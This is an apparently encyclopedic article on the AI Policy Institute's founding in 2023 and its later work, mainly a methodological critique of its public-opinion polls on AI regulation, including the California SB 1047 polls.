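# The AI Policy Institute: its founding in 2023 and its development since

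## How and why the institute was founded in 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), also called the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, is a US nonprofit that polls Americans about artificial intelligence and uses the results to argue for government action against catastrophic risks. Daniel Colson, a startup founder, launched it in August 2023 and still runs it.

AIPI launched less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained 100 million users in two months, according to a guest on an Intel podcast. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called in an open letter for AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction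 from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and AIPI asked voters about a nearly identical sentence in its first poll. In June Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced a framework for AI legislation.

New policy groups came to Washington as attention to AI grew there. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023), a report by the journalist Louise Matsakis for the news site Semafor, described several well-financed ones. Most had links to effective altruism, a charity movement that began with causes such as global poverty and animal welfare and later turned toward long-run dangers, including advanced AI. AIPI differed from these groups mainly in its use of opinion polls, though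 polling on AI was not new. The research group AI Impacts keeps a list of US surveys on AI that includes one from 2021, in which the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 people how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 37% were concerned, 18% excited and 45% equally both. Colson's idea was to poll often on current policy questions in order to change policy.

The public first heard of AIPI on August 9, 2023, when Axios published *Exclusive poll*, a short news item on a survey that the polling company YouGov had run for the new think tank. The institute's press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gives a fuller account of its purpose.

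### Daniel Colson

Colson was 30 that autumn. He had co-founded Reserve in 2017 and founded CampusPA, which recruits executive assistants, in 2020, according to an older copy of the AI Policy Institute's About page. In its launch release, AIPI described Reserve as a provider of financial services in places with high inflation and did not mention that it was a cryptocurrency venture. Reserve's product was a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a constant value, in this case one US dollar. CryptoSlate's *Coinbase, Peter Thiel Back New ‘Reserve’ Stablecoin* reported that Reserve raised $5 million in its first funding round from more than 40 funds and individual investors, including the venture capitalist Peter Thiel and the exchange Coinbase. Colson's profile on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, also lists Sam Altman as a backer. Altman heads OpenAI, one of the firms that AIPI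 wants the government to restrain.

AIPI says Colson spent the other half of his career researching theoretical sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk. He helped Samo Burja write *Great Founder Theory*, a book-length manuscript. Palladium's *Digital Salon with Samo Burja* (2020) describes Burja as the founder and president of Bismarck Analysis, which advises clients on institutional design and strategy. In *Why I'm Writing a Book*, Burja summarises his theory as the claim that society rests on a small number of working institutions created by exceptional individuals. Colson himself researched how AI weapons affect military strategy and political stability. In August 2023 he had articles forthcoming on a targeting and command product that Palantir, a defence software company, had supplied for use in Ukraine.

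AIPI's biography of Colson made no mention of effective altruism. Matsakis found a 2016 speaker biography that listed him as co-director of a project to start effective altruist student groups at every college. By October 2023 he was keeping his distance from the movement. Its reputation had suffered badly when one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested on fraud charges. Matsakis still placed AIPI in the same ideological tradition as the other new groups and thought lawmakers would need to hear from people outside it.

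### The plan in the launch release

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described politicians as "political actors" and reasoned that an organisation that wants something from them should bring evidence about voters. It planned to start with frequent surveys on AI in general and on particular proposals in Congress, including those of Schumer, Lieu, Buck and Senator Richard Blumenthal. It would then use the results to show politicians and the press that voters in both parties wanted caution. AIPI also expected a steady supply of polls to give it access to lawmakers and establish it as an expert on AI safety, a subject on which few of them had their own advisers. It would then use that position to press for legislation.

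The legislation AIPI wanted had a fairly specific aim. The institute said it would concentrate on preventing catastrophe and extinction, while much of the public discussion was about jobs. It was vague about what the legislation would contain, speaking of guardrails and oversight for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Colson explained the worry to Matsakis by asking, "What happens when you take GPT-4 and scale it up by a billion?"

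AIPI acknowledged a gap in this plan. It wrote that politicians have an incentive to support a slowdown because a strong majority of voters do (72% in the launch poll), but it conceded that AI was less salient than other political issues because the technology had so far had only moderate effects. Both can be true, since a question about whether AI should go faster or slower measures which side people take, while salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with inflation, health care or immigration. Pollsters measure salience with other questions. Gallup, for example, asks people to name the most important problem facing the country.

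A legislator loses votes over an issue when it is salient, meaning that voters care enough about it to switch candidates. Suppose that 72% of a district would prefer slower AI development but only one voter in a hundred would switch candidates over it. A representative who ignores the majority then risks about one point at the next election, and may well risk more by opposing companies that care mainly about this issue. So the incentive AIPI described was mostly potential in 2023. It would become real if AI started to affect people's lives more, as AIPI expected, or if someone made voters care sooner. AIPI has kept trying to make voters care. On a 2026 fundraising page, it described its method as aligning political incentives, with media work to raise voters' awareness and polls to show officials what voters prefer.

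Low salience does have an advantage for a group like AIPI. When the parties have not yet taken sides and few politicians have a settled view, a poll showing that Democrats and Republicans agree can reassure a nervous politician that a position is safe. This effect is weaker than fear of losing a seat, but it is plausible, and AIPI's early emphasis on bipartisan majorities was well suited to producing it.

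The journalist Ezra Klein worried about AI but doubted that telling the industry "we're going to slow you down" was a winning political position. He said this on the podcast episode *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), which came out three days after YouGov finished interviewing for AIPI, and added that he would try to slow AI by "forcing it to be better". The majority for a slowdown in AIPI's poll does not settle whether he was right, because respondents stated a preference without having to give anything up, while Klein was talking about a position that has to survive opponents, lobbying and competing promises.

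### How an online poll is made

The whole plan depends on the surveys. For the launch poll, YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online, in English, from July 18 to 21, 2023. Companies like YouGov draw such samples from a web panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. A panel is cheap and quick to use, but it includes only people who chose to join, so the company cannot draw names at random from the whole electorate.

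Weighting is meant to correct the mismatch. If graduates make up half of the sample but only 40% of voters, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2, which brings the shares to 40% and 60%. Real polls do this on several traits at once, such as age, sex, race and education. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because chance affects the total more when some answers count for more than others. In the example, 1,000 weighted interviews are about as precise as 960 unweighted ones. Statisticians call the smaller number the effective sample size.

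The margin of error expresses this chance variation. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. For 1,001 people, that maximum is 3.1 percentage points. AIPI reported 3.3, which implies an effective sample of roughly 880, a normal reduction from weighting. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* gives a margin of 3.2 points for AIPI's September survey of 1,118 voters. Margins for subgroups are wider. For example, the margin for 350 Republicans is above five points even before weighting.

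That number does not include two larger sources of error. People who join web panels may differ from other voters in ways that weighting on age or education does not correct, such as their comfort with technology, an obvious concern in a survey about AI. The wording of a question can also change the results by far more than three points. Readers can check the wording only if the pollster publishes the toplines, which give each question as asked and the overall answers. For its first poll, AIPI published both the toplines and the crosstabs, which break down the same answers by party, age and other groups.

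### Measuring opinion and moving it

AIPI said it would fill several gaps, including the lack of an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. It was unusually frank about wanting to shape opinion. A pollster with that aim has a reason to ask questions that will show the public already agrees with it, and press coverage of one-sided results may then persuade more people.

News outlets differed in whether they mentioned AIPI's position on AI. Axios said that AIPI favoured a cautious approach. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* accurately described it as a think tank aimed at measuring opinion and offering policy expertise, but did not say which policies it favoured. In a review of the year's polling, AI Impacts called it "a pro-caution advocacy organization" and warned that some other sponsors of polls might have agendas too.

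The same review contains the best early evidence that AIPI was not simply wording its polls to get high numbers. When AIPI and YouGov asked about a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, 49% supported it and 25% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% support and 25% opposition after showing people arguments for and against a pause on AI research. YouGov found 56% and 80% support in two surveys about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The questions differ, since "legally enforced" sounds harsher than "six-month", but an advocate seeking the highest possible figure would have been unlikely to choose AIPI's wording.

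The institute's reporting of its figures is less reassuring. The launch release gives the share of voters who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in the subheading and 86% in the list of findings. A copy of the AI Policy Institute's home page from March 2026 says that 82% would slow AI down and 8% would speed it up, but the release gives the first figure as 72%. This was probably a copying error, since 82% is also the launch poll's figure for distrust of technology executives. Still, the error overstates support for the institute's cause by ten points, which is what a sceptic of its polling would expect.

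An organisation can both campaign and run polls credibly, up to a point. An outside company collected the answers, and anyone can read the questions and compare them with other pollsters' work, so each AIPI result can be judged on its own merits. It is harder to check how AIPI chose which questions to ask and which results to put in a headline. A careful reader would therefore treat its polling like any campaign's, checking the wording first and then looking for a similar question from someone with less at stake.

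### Staff, legal form and first money

It is unclear who else was involved at the start. The launch release calls Colson AIPI's founder in one paragraph and its co-founder in another, without naming a second founder. The older About page also calls him "co-founder" and lists no one else in its team section. The podcast page for *Daniel Colson on the American Public's Perception of AI* (2024) calls him "Co-Founder and CEO", again without naming another founder. The current About page calls him "founder". Either a co-founder left early without publicity, or "co-founder" was a mistake that others repeated. No job advertisement from 2023 has been found, nor has any press contact or team page naming another early employee or adviser. An AIPI advertisement for a communications job mentions policy and polling teams, but it dates from 2025.

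AIPI was apparently small, but it told Matsakis that by October 2023 it had met with two dozen lawmakers and was planning to start formal lobbying soon.

That last step has legal consequences, because US tax law sorts most nonprofits of this kind into two categories, named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare group, may lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no deduction. A charity may freely tell a senator what voters think about AI, which counts as education, but asking the senator to vote for a particular bill is lobbying. Groups that want to do a lot of both often set up two organisations, as Colson eventually did. AIPI is a 501(c)(3), and its sister group, the AI Policy Network, raises money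 for lobbying as a 501(c)(4), as Starr explains in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*.

Before it has charitable status, a new project can also take donations through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money on the project's behalf. In 2023 the grant programme Lightspeed Grants offered sponsorship through Hack Club Bank to applicants without a charity, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*. It is not known whether AIPI had a sponsor in its first months.

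Colson told Matsakis that the institute's first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and that he was still raising more. The funding of some other AI policy groups was easier to trace. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had support from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million for AI governance work from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

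The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on grants, later became a major source of AIPI's money. AIPI does not appear in SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the months before the launch, or in SFF's (2023) table for the second half of the year, which also includes Lightspeed Grants. Both tables list most grants but not all, so early support from Tallinn is unlikely but possible.

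US law allows charities to keep their donors' names private, and many do. But AIPI's secrecy fits poorly with its complaint at its launch that most people working on AI either had "a vested interest in advancing AI" or were academics. AIPI had backers from the technology industry, and because it did not name them, outsiders could not check what interests they had.

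## The first national polls, July to September 2023

AIPI gave the main results of its July 2023 survey of 1,001 voters to Axios for publication on August 9 and released more on August 11. In early September YouGov questioned another 1,118 voters, and AIPI issued two press releases from that survey. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), YouGov weighted the July sample by gender, age, race, education and region, using census data, voter registration lists and the 2020 presidential vote. Weighting by past vote guards against a sample with too many supporters of one party, which matters because AIPI stresses agreement between the parties.

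AIPI paraphrased its questions in the launch release, sometimes loosely. Much of the original wording is in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until early 2024.

### What YouGov asked in July

The finding on technology executives came from asking respondents whether they agreed that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". 82% agreed and 13% disagreed. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce too much agreement, because some people agree with almost any statement. The same problem appeared in a 2023 Sentience Institute survey of Americans about AI. In that survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The shares add up to 108%, so at least 8% would apparently have said yes to either version.

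Still, the distrust was real. In June 2023 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of respondents did not trust the groups and companies developing AI to do so responsibly, according to AI Impacts. But the level of distrust depended on the question. When Ipsos asked a month later whether people trusted AI companies to keep the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, 48% agreed and 42% disagreed.

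On regulation, 56% supported "a federal agency regulating the use of artificial intelligence", 14% opposed it and 30% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) described this as a margin of more than three to one, and two to one among Republicans. VPA's *AI Polling Report* (2023), from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, includes a nearly identical question, asked in September, that recorded no "unsure" answers. Support was 62% and opposition 38%, and Republicans split 54% to 46%. AIPI did not exaggerate the support, but its ratios were large because many people had no opinion yet, and those people could still come to support or oppose an agency once a real bill had opponents.

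AIPI also wrote that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Voters had been asked how concerned they were about such a threat, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very, 33% somewhat and 18% not at all. AIPI added up the first three groups, although a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think unlikely. In April, YouGov's own poll had found only 46% concerned about AI causing human extinction and 40% not concerned.

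Three surveys that summer can be compared more directly because they all asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In AIPI's survey, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Rethink Priorities found 59% and 26%, and YouGov's own poll found 55% and 18%. AIPI polled voters rather than all adults, which may explain part of the gap. Its questionnaire also included many other questions about the dangers of AI, which may have made respondents more worried.

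The question on general feelings had five possible answers, from "mostly excited" to "mostly concerned", with "totally neutral" in the middle. Sixty-two percent were concerned, 21% excited and 16% neutral. AIPI (2025) used the same scale in a later survey to ask whether people were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned". People with mixed feelings are not totally neutral, so this scale pushes them to one side. Pew offered "equally" excited and concerned as an option in 2021, and 45% chose it, though that was before ChatGPT.

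AIPI's launch release left out one result that was awkward for a group founded to prevent extinction from AI. Of seven possible risks from AI, respondents worried most about hackers using it to get their personal data (81%).

### The two disputed figures

The launch release gave two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share of respondents who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. The toplines support 86%, since 28% thought it extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. AIPI's home page still had 83% in November 2026.

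AIPI's release gave the split on slowing down AI as 72% to 8%, which is wrong because it combines answers to two different YouGov questions. In one, asked after respondents read brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development", which matches the 82% to 8% on AIPI's home page. In the other, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly.

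The 82% is a real result, not a copying error, and at its launch AIPI advertised a figure ten points below the highest it had. Axios repeated the mismatched pair of figures. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave the correct 82% and 8% on the day of the launch. It also included numbers missing from the release, such as the 13% who disagreed about executives, so its reporter had probably read the toplines.

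More seriously, all five polling figures on the home page date from July 2023, and AIPI was still presenting them in the present tense, without a date, more than three years later.

### Policies and open models

On August 11, AIPI released the July survey's results on policy proposals. It reported that 76% of respondents wanted AI-generated images to carry proof of their origin and 65% wanted developers to demonstrate that advanced models are safe before releasing them. A package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits had 64% support, and international regulation of military AI had 60%. Opposition to these proposals ranged from 9% to 17%. Respondents had read brief arguments before answering, which may have influenced them, but Ipsos found similar or higher support for specific rules that year without AIPI's involvement: 74% for requiring developers to have licences or certifications,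 77% for security testing before release and 76% for telling users when AI made something.

YouGov ran the second survey from September 2 to 6. Its most technical question was about open-sourcing, which means publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or modify it. After reading brief arguments, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it and 30% took neither side. The AI Policy Institute explained that it had left the term "weights" out of the question, at "a slight cost of technical precision", because few respondents would know it. That was sensible, but it also means that many respondents were forming an opinion on the spot from a few lines of text.

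AIPI's 71% to 29% result for caution came from a question with two positions and no undecided option. One position was that the risks of AI exceed its benefits and "we should err on the side of caution". The other was that too much caution would make society miss some of the benefits. Each position combined more than one idea, so someone who expected AI to do more good than harm but wanted companies to be careful had to choose caution. In its headline, AIPI counted that person among the 71% who think the risks are greater. Other surveys that year got widely different results on whether AI would do more good or harm. Rethink Priorities found 49% expecting more good and 31% more harm, while Monmouth University found 9% and 41%.

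In the same survey, 68% thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what is best for the public, while 31% attributed the calls to self-interest. This result is in tension with the July finding that voters overwhelmingly opposed letting executives regulate themselves.

On September 19 AIPI published the rest of the findings in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. Of the voters polled, 73% wanted AI companies to be liable for harm from their technology and 11% did not, while 77% supported a law requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. On a question central to AIPI's mission, 46% preferred to focus on powerful but unknown threats and 22% on weaker, known ones in the near term. Colson said voters were not worried about the United States "falling behind China". None of the findings listed in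 the release measured that worry, and 73% of voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing.

### How the answer options change the slowdown result

Other organisations also asked about the pace of AI, but many gave people different choices. The polling company Public First offered "the same pace" as an answer in March 2023. The Sentience Institute asked whether development was too fast, fine or too slow. In January 2024 the survey company Verasight summarised the case for each side and let people choose neither, according to its *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*. The Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) offered only two answers: companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, or quickly and accept mistakes.

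| Survey | Choice offered | Slower | Middle answer | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2023 | "Slowly and deliberately" or speed up | 82% | none | 8% |
| Harris for Axios, 2025 | Slowly and right, or quickly with mistakes | 77% | none | 23% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | Slow down or develop more quickly | 72% | none | 12% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Too fast, fine or too slow | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
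| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow down, neither or speed up | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow, same pace or accelerate | 33% | 39% | 11% |

The share wanting slower development is above 70% in every survey without a middle answer and below 50% in every survey with one. Most people who are content with the current pace seem to pick "slower" when they can only choose between slower and faster. In Public First's survey, 33% wanted AI to slow down and 39% wanted the same pace. These add up to 72%, the same share that favored slowing down when AIPI offered no middle answer. The shares for faster development are also nearly equal, at 11% and 12%. The surveys were four months apart, so the exact match is partly luck.

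The extra ten points for "slowly and deliberately" probably come from "deliberately", which describes a way of working as well as a speed. Few people would ask engineers to be less deliberate. The Harris question also covered more than speed, since it tied going quickly to making mistakes. Verasight described better lives and a richer economy as gains from faster development, and its support for speeding up was the highest of the six. AIPI's "slowly and deliberately" question also followed short arguments, yet only 8% wanted more speed, so arguments alone do not explain the difference.

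Support fell further, to 49%, when AIPI asked about a specific measure, the legally enforced pause. Of the same respondents, 82% had chosen to go slowly, so at least 33% wanted caution but did not support the pause. Public First found even less support for a complete ban on new AI research, which 24% called a good idea and 48% a bad one.

In all six surveys, people who wanted AI to go slower outnumbered those who wanted it faster by about two to one or more. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) likewise reported that most people prefer slowing AI to accelerating it. AIPI told politicians that a "strong majority" of voters supported a slowdown, but in 2023 that was true only when voters were not given the option of keeping the current pace. AIPI has since had a public dispute over the wording of questions about California's SB 1047. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report*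 (2026) describes its June 2026 test of whether voters' preferences hold when the wording changes.

### What other pollsters found in 2026

By 2026, the majority who thought AI was developing too quickly no longer depended on leaving out the middle answer. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. It used a probability-based panel, whose members NORC selects at random instead of taking volunteers, which removes one of the main doubts about AIPI's samples. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that another 27% thought the pace was about right.

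Two polls from earlier in the year gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said too quickly, 19% said the pace was right and 2% said too slowly. YouGov (2026) found 65%, 22% and 1% for the same answers around the start of June. On the most similar question from 2023, asked by the Sentience Institute, 49% said too fast. The organisations and samples differ, so the rise of about 15 points is approximate, but it is too large to be due to chance.

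Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, comes closer to measuring whether people want AI slowed down than polls that ask whether it moves too fast. Given four options for what US companies should do, 30% of adults wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% falls between AIPI's two results from 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac also asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86% supported and 9% opposed.

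Other AIPI findings now have independent support too. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, close to AIPI's 76%. This time, two of the four answers expressed little or no concern. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It conducted the poll after recent warnings about rogue AI agents, so some of the concern may fade as those warnings leave the news.

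The agreement between the parties looks less secure. In AIPI's launch poll, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats were concerned about a threat to humanity. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 54% and 76%. Different samples may explain some of the change, but President Trump had by then opposed slowing AI down, citing competition with China, and voters often follow their party's leader on issues they have not thought much about. A partisan divide would be a problem for AIPI, which has relied on bipartisan majorities since its launch.

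## Polling on bills and candidates, late 2023 to 2024

In its July and September 2023 polls, AIPI mostly asked how people felt about AI and which kinds of rules they favoured. From that autumn, it also asked about choices facing voters and politicians, including a presidential order, a California bill and the candidates on a ballot.

### Candidates who would regulate AI

In AIPI's *New Poll* of January 15, 2024, 1,021 voters nationwide chose between two imaginary candidates in their district. One supported regulating AI because its risks are large, and the other wanted the government not to intervene because the economic benefits could be significant. The candidate who favoured regulation won by 76% to 24%, with support from 71% of Republicans. Voters were much less sure which of the actual presidential contenders they trusted more on AI: 32% chose Joe Biden, 29% chose Donald Trump and 36%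 did not know.

The 76% indicates which way people lean when AI is the only thing they know about a candidate. It is weak evidence of how they would vote, because respondents had no party or other issue to weigh against AI and could not answer that they did not care. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July poll about a pending California bill, came closer to measuring salience. AIPI asked how people would react if their state representative supported the bill. Only 38% said they would be more likely to vote for the representative, 16% said they would be more likely to vote against, and 47% said it would make no difference. Even the 38% is probably too high, since people tend to overstate how much an issue affects their vote when a pollster asks about it alone.

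Another AIPI survey shows how much omitting an answer option can matter, even among the same respondents. On May 3, apparently in 2024, AIPI asked 1,053 people whether AI progress should go faster or slower, and 83% chose slower. But only 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% chose "not sure".

### From YouGov to AIPI's own surveys

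By 2024 AIPI was running its polls itself. The last YouGov survey that AIPI is known to have commissioned ended on September 6, 2023. On October 25 and 26, AIPI and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation, questioned 1,105 Californians through web panels, according to AIPI's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. The switch therefore happened within those seven weeks. For a survey on the executive order on AI that Biden signed on October 30, AIPI used Lucid, a marketplace where researchers buy access to people on many different panels. In that survey 69% supported the order and 15% opposed it, according to AIPI's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support...*

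The October poll with Encode Justice, AIPI's first in California, concerned SB 294, a preliminary bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. 74% of respondents wanted companies to test and certify powerful models. Wiener followed SB 294 with SB 1047 in February 2024. Encode Justice became one of SB 1047's three co-sponsors and campaigned for it, and AIPI polled on the bill that summer.

AIPI did not explain the switch in its press releases, but speed and cost are likely reasons. YouGov's two surveys took four and five days, while most of AIPI's took one or two, which is useful when legislators are about to vote. The switch also made the polling less independent, because AIPI was campaigning on AI policy and now wrote the questions, bought the sample and calculated the weights without an outside polling company. It kept publishing toplines and crosstabs, so readers could still check the wording,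 but they had to trust AIPI on the sampling and weighting.

In its July 2024 toplines, AIPI says it weighted responses by education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement", which it does not define. It does not list age, which YouGov had used. This omission is strange because age was related to the answers. In the January poll, 84% of voters aged 65 or over preferred the candidate who would regulate AI, eight points more than among all voters. AIPI also still relied on volunteers, unlike AP-NORC (2023), which contacts randomly chosen households by mail, email, telephone and in person.

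### How many people a poll is worth

Each margin of error that AIPI publishes implies an effective sample size, *n*. The maximum margin is 0.98/√*n*, so *n* = (0.98 ÷ margin)². For example, a margin of ±3.5 points gives (0.98 ÷ 0.035)² = 784.

| AIPI poll | Respondents | Margin | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (by YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| October 2023, California | 1,105 | ±4.4 | about 500 |
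| January 2024 | 1,021 | ±5.1 | about 370 |
| July 2024, California | 1,000 | ±5.2 | about 360 |
| September 2024, California | 1,018 | ±3.5 | about 780 |
| June 2026 | about 1,000 | ±4.2 | about 540 |

The July 2024 poll had about as many interviews as the July 2023 poll, but its effective sample size was less than half as large. A drop that large suggests that the respondents differed a lot from the electorate and that AIPI had to weight some of them heavily. The September 2024 poll was much more precise with the same general method, so running its own surveys did not necessarily make AIPI's results imprecise.

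### Competing polls on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required safety plans from developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have made those developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

AIPI polled Californians about the bill in July, on August 4 and 5 (*Poll*), and again later in August. Meanwhile, the bill's opponents promoted a survey by the polling company Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024) summarised that survey in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* without naming a client. The American Prospect identified the client as the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, which answered the magazine's questions about the survey's wording. In September, AIPI ran another poll,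 with questions Colson wrote with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll, 2024 | Sample | Telling phrases in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | "appropriate precautions", "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 voters, ±4.9 | similar arguments for and against | 65% | 25% |
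| Chamber of Commerce, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.1 | "small startup companies", "state bureaucrats" | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | Californians, ±4.2 | "appropriate precautions" | 70% | – |
| AIPI and Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | "centralization of power", "biological weapons" | 62% | 25% |

The Chamber's margin of error, ±3.09, is exactly what the formula gives for 1,005 unweighted interviews. Marquette Law School (2024) also surveyed 1,005 people that summer but reported ±4, because it allowed for the effect of weighting. Most of AIPI's margins are wider than the Chamber's, partly because AIPI reports them more carefully.

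In July, AIPI told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models "cause catastrophic harm and they did not take appropriate precautions". Few people would side with a company that skipped precautions and caused a catastrophe, so this description helped the supporters before either side had made its case. Respondents then read the supporters' argument, which mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, and then the opponents' argument that the bill would hurt innovation, create red tape and drive companies out of California. They also read that opponents accused the other side of "fear mongering", an attack on people's motives that probably made the opponents sound less reasonable.

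The Chamber's question was much worse. It included no argument for the bill and did not mention safety. Respondents read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Just before this, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's text on penalties. A Democratic strategist unaffiliated with the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that only 46% of respondents opposed the bill.

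The bill's sponsors used one-sided questions too. In May, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, found 77% support among 800 likely voters. The question mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the power grid and gave no argument against the bill. David Binder Research picked respondents from voter records and reached many by phone, which is a sounder way to sample than a web panel but does not correct for a one-sided question. In September another co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, publicised a national YouGov poll in which 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill. Wording probably explains most of the 49-point gap between the sponsors' 77% and the Chamber's 28%. AIPI's own polls included arguments from both sides, and their results were closer to the sponsors' figure than to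 the Chamber's.

Support was lower than 59% on some other questions in AIPI's July poll. Asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 47% of respondents said yes and 38% were unsure. Requiring safety measures on advanced models had 74% support, but the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would enforce the bill, had only 53%.

### How campaigners used the results

In its early August poll, AIPI asked about changes to SB 1047 that the AI company Anthropic had proposed. It found that 69% of respondents wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with holding companies liable only afterwards. It also found that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it. Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the existing version. Ten days after the poll, Wiener amended the bill in response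 to industry objections and removed the division.

Most respondents probably had no views on such details before AIPI asked. AIPI also asked whether companies should be able to redact their published safety protocols, and 51% said no. This answer may express a general distrust of technology companies, and a legislator deciding between two drafts of a clause learns little from it.

The most widely repeated result from July was also one of the least reliable. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) highlighted tech workers' support for the bill, 64% to 17%. After the Assembly passed the bill in August, Wiener's office said in a press release on the State Senate website that tech workers were "even more likely" than the general public to support it. But the two groups differed by five points in AIPI's July poll, which had an effective sample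 size of only about 360. If tech workers made up a tenth of that sample, the margin of error for them would be about 16 points. The poll is good evidence that tech workers did not overwhelmingly oppose the bill, but it cannot show that they supported it more than other Californians did.

### The joint poll with Dean Ball

The Guardian reported that opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or commissioned them. AIPI responded by writing its next questionnaire with Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes him as a "prominent SB 1047 critic" who later became a White House adviser on AI.

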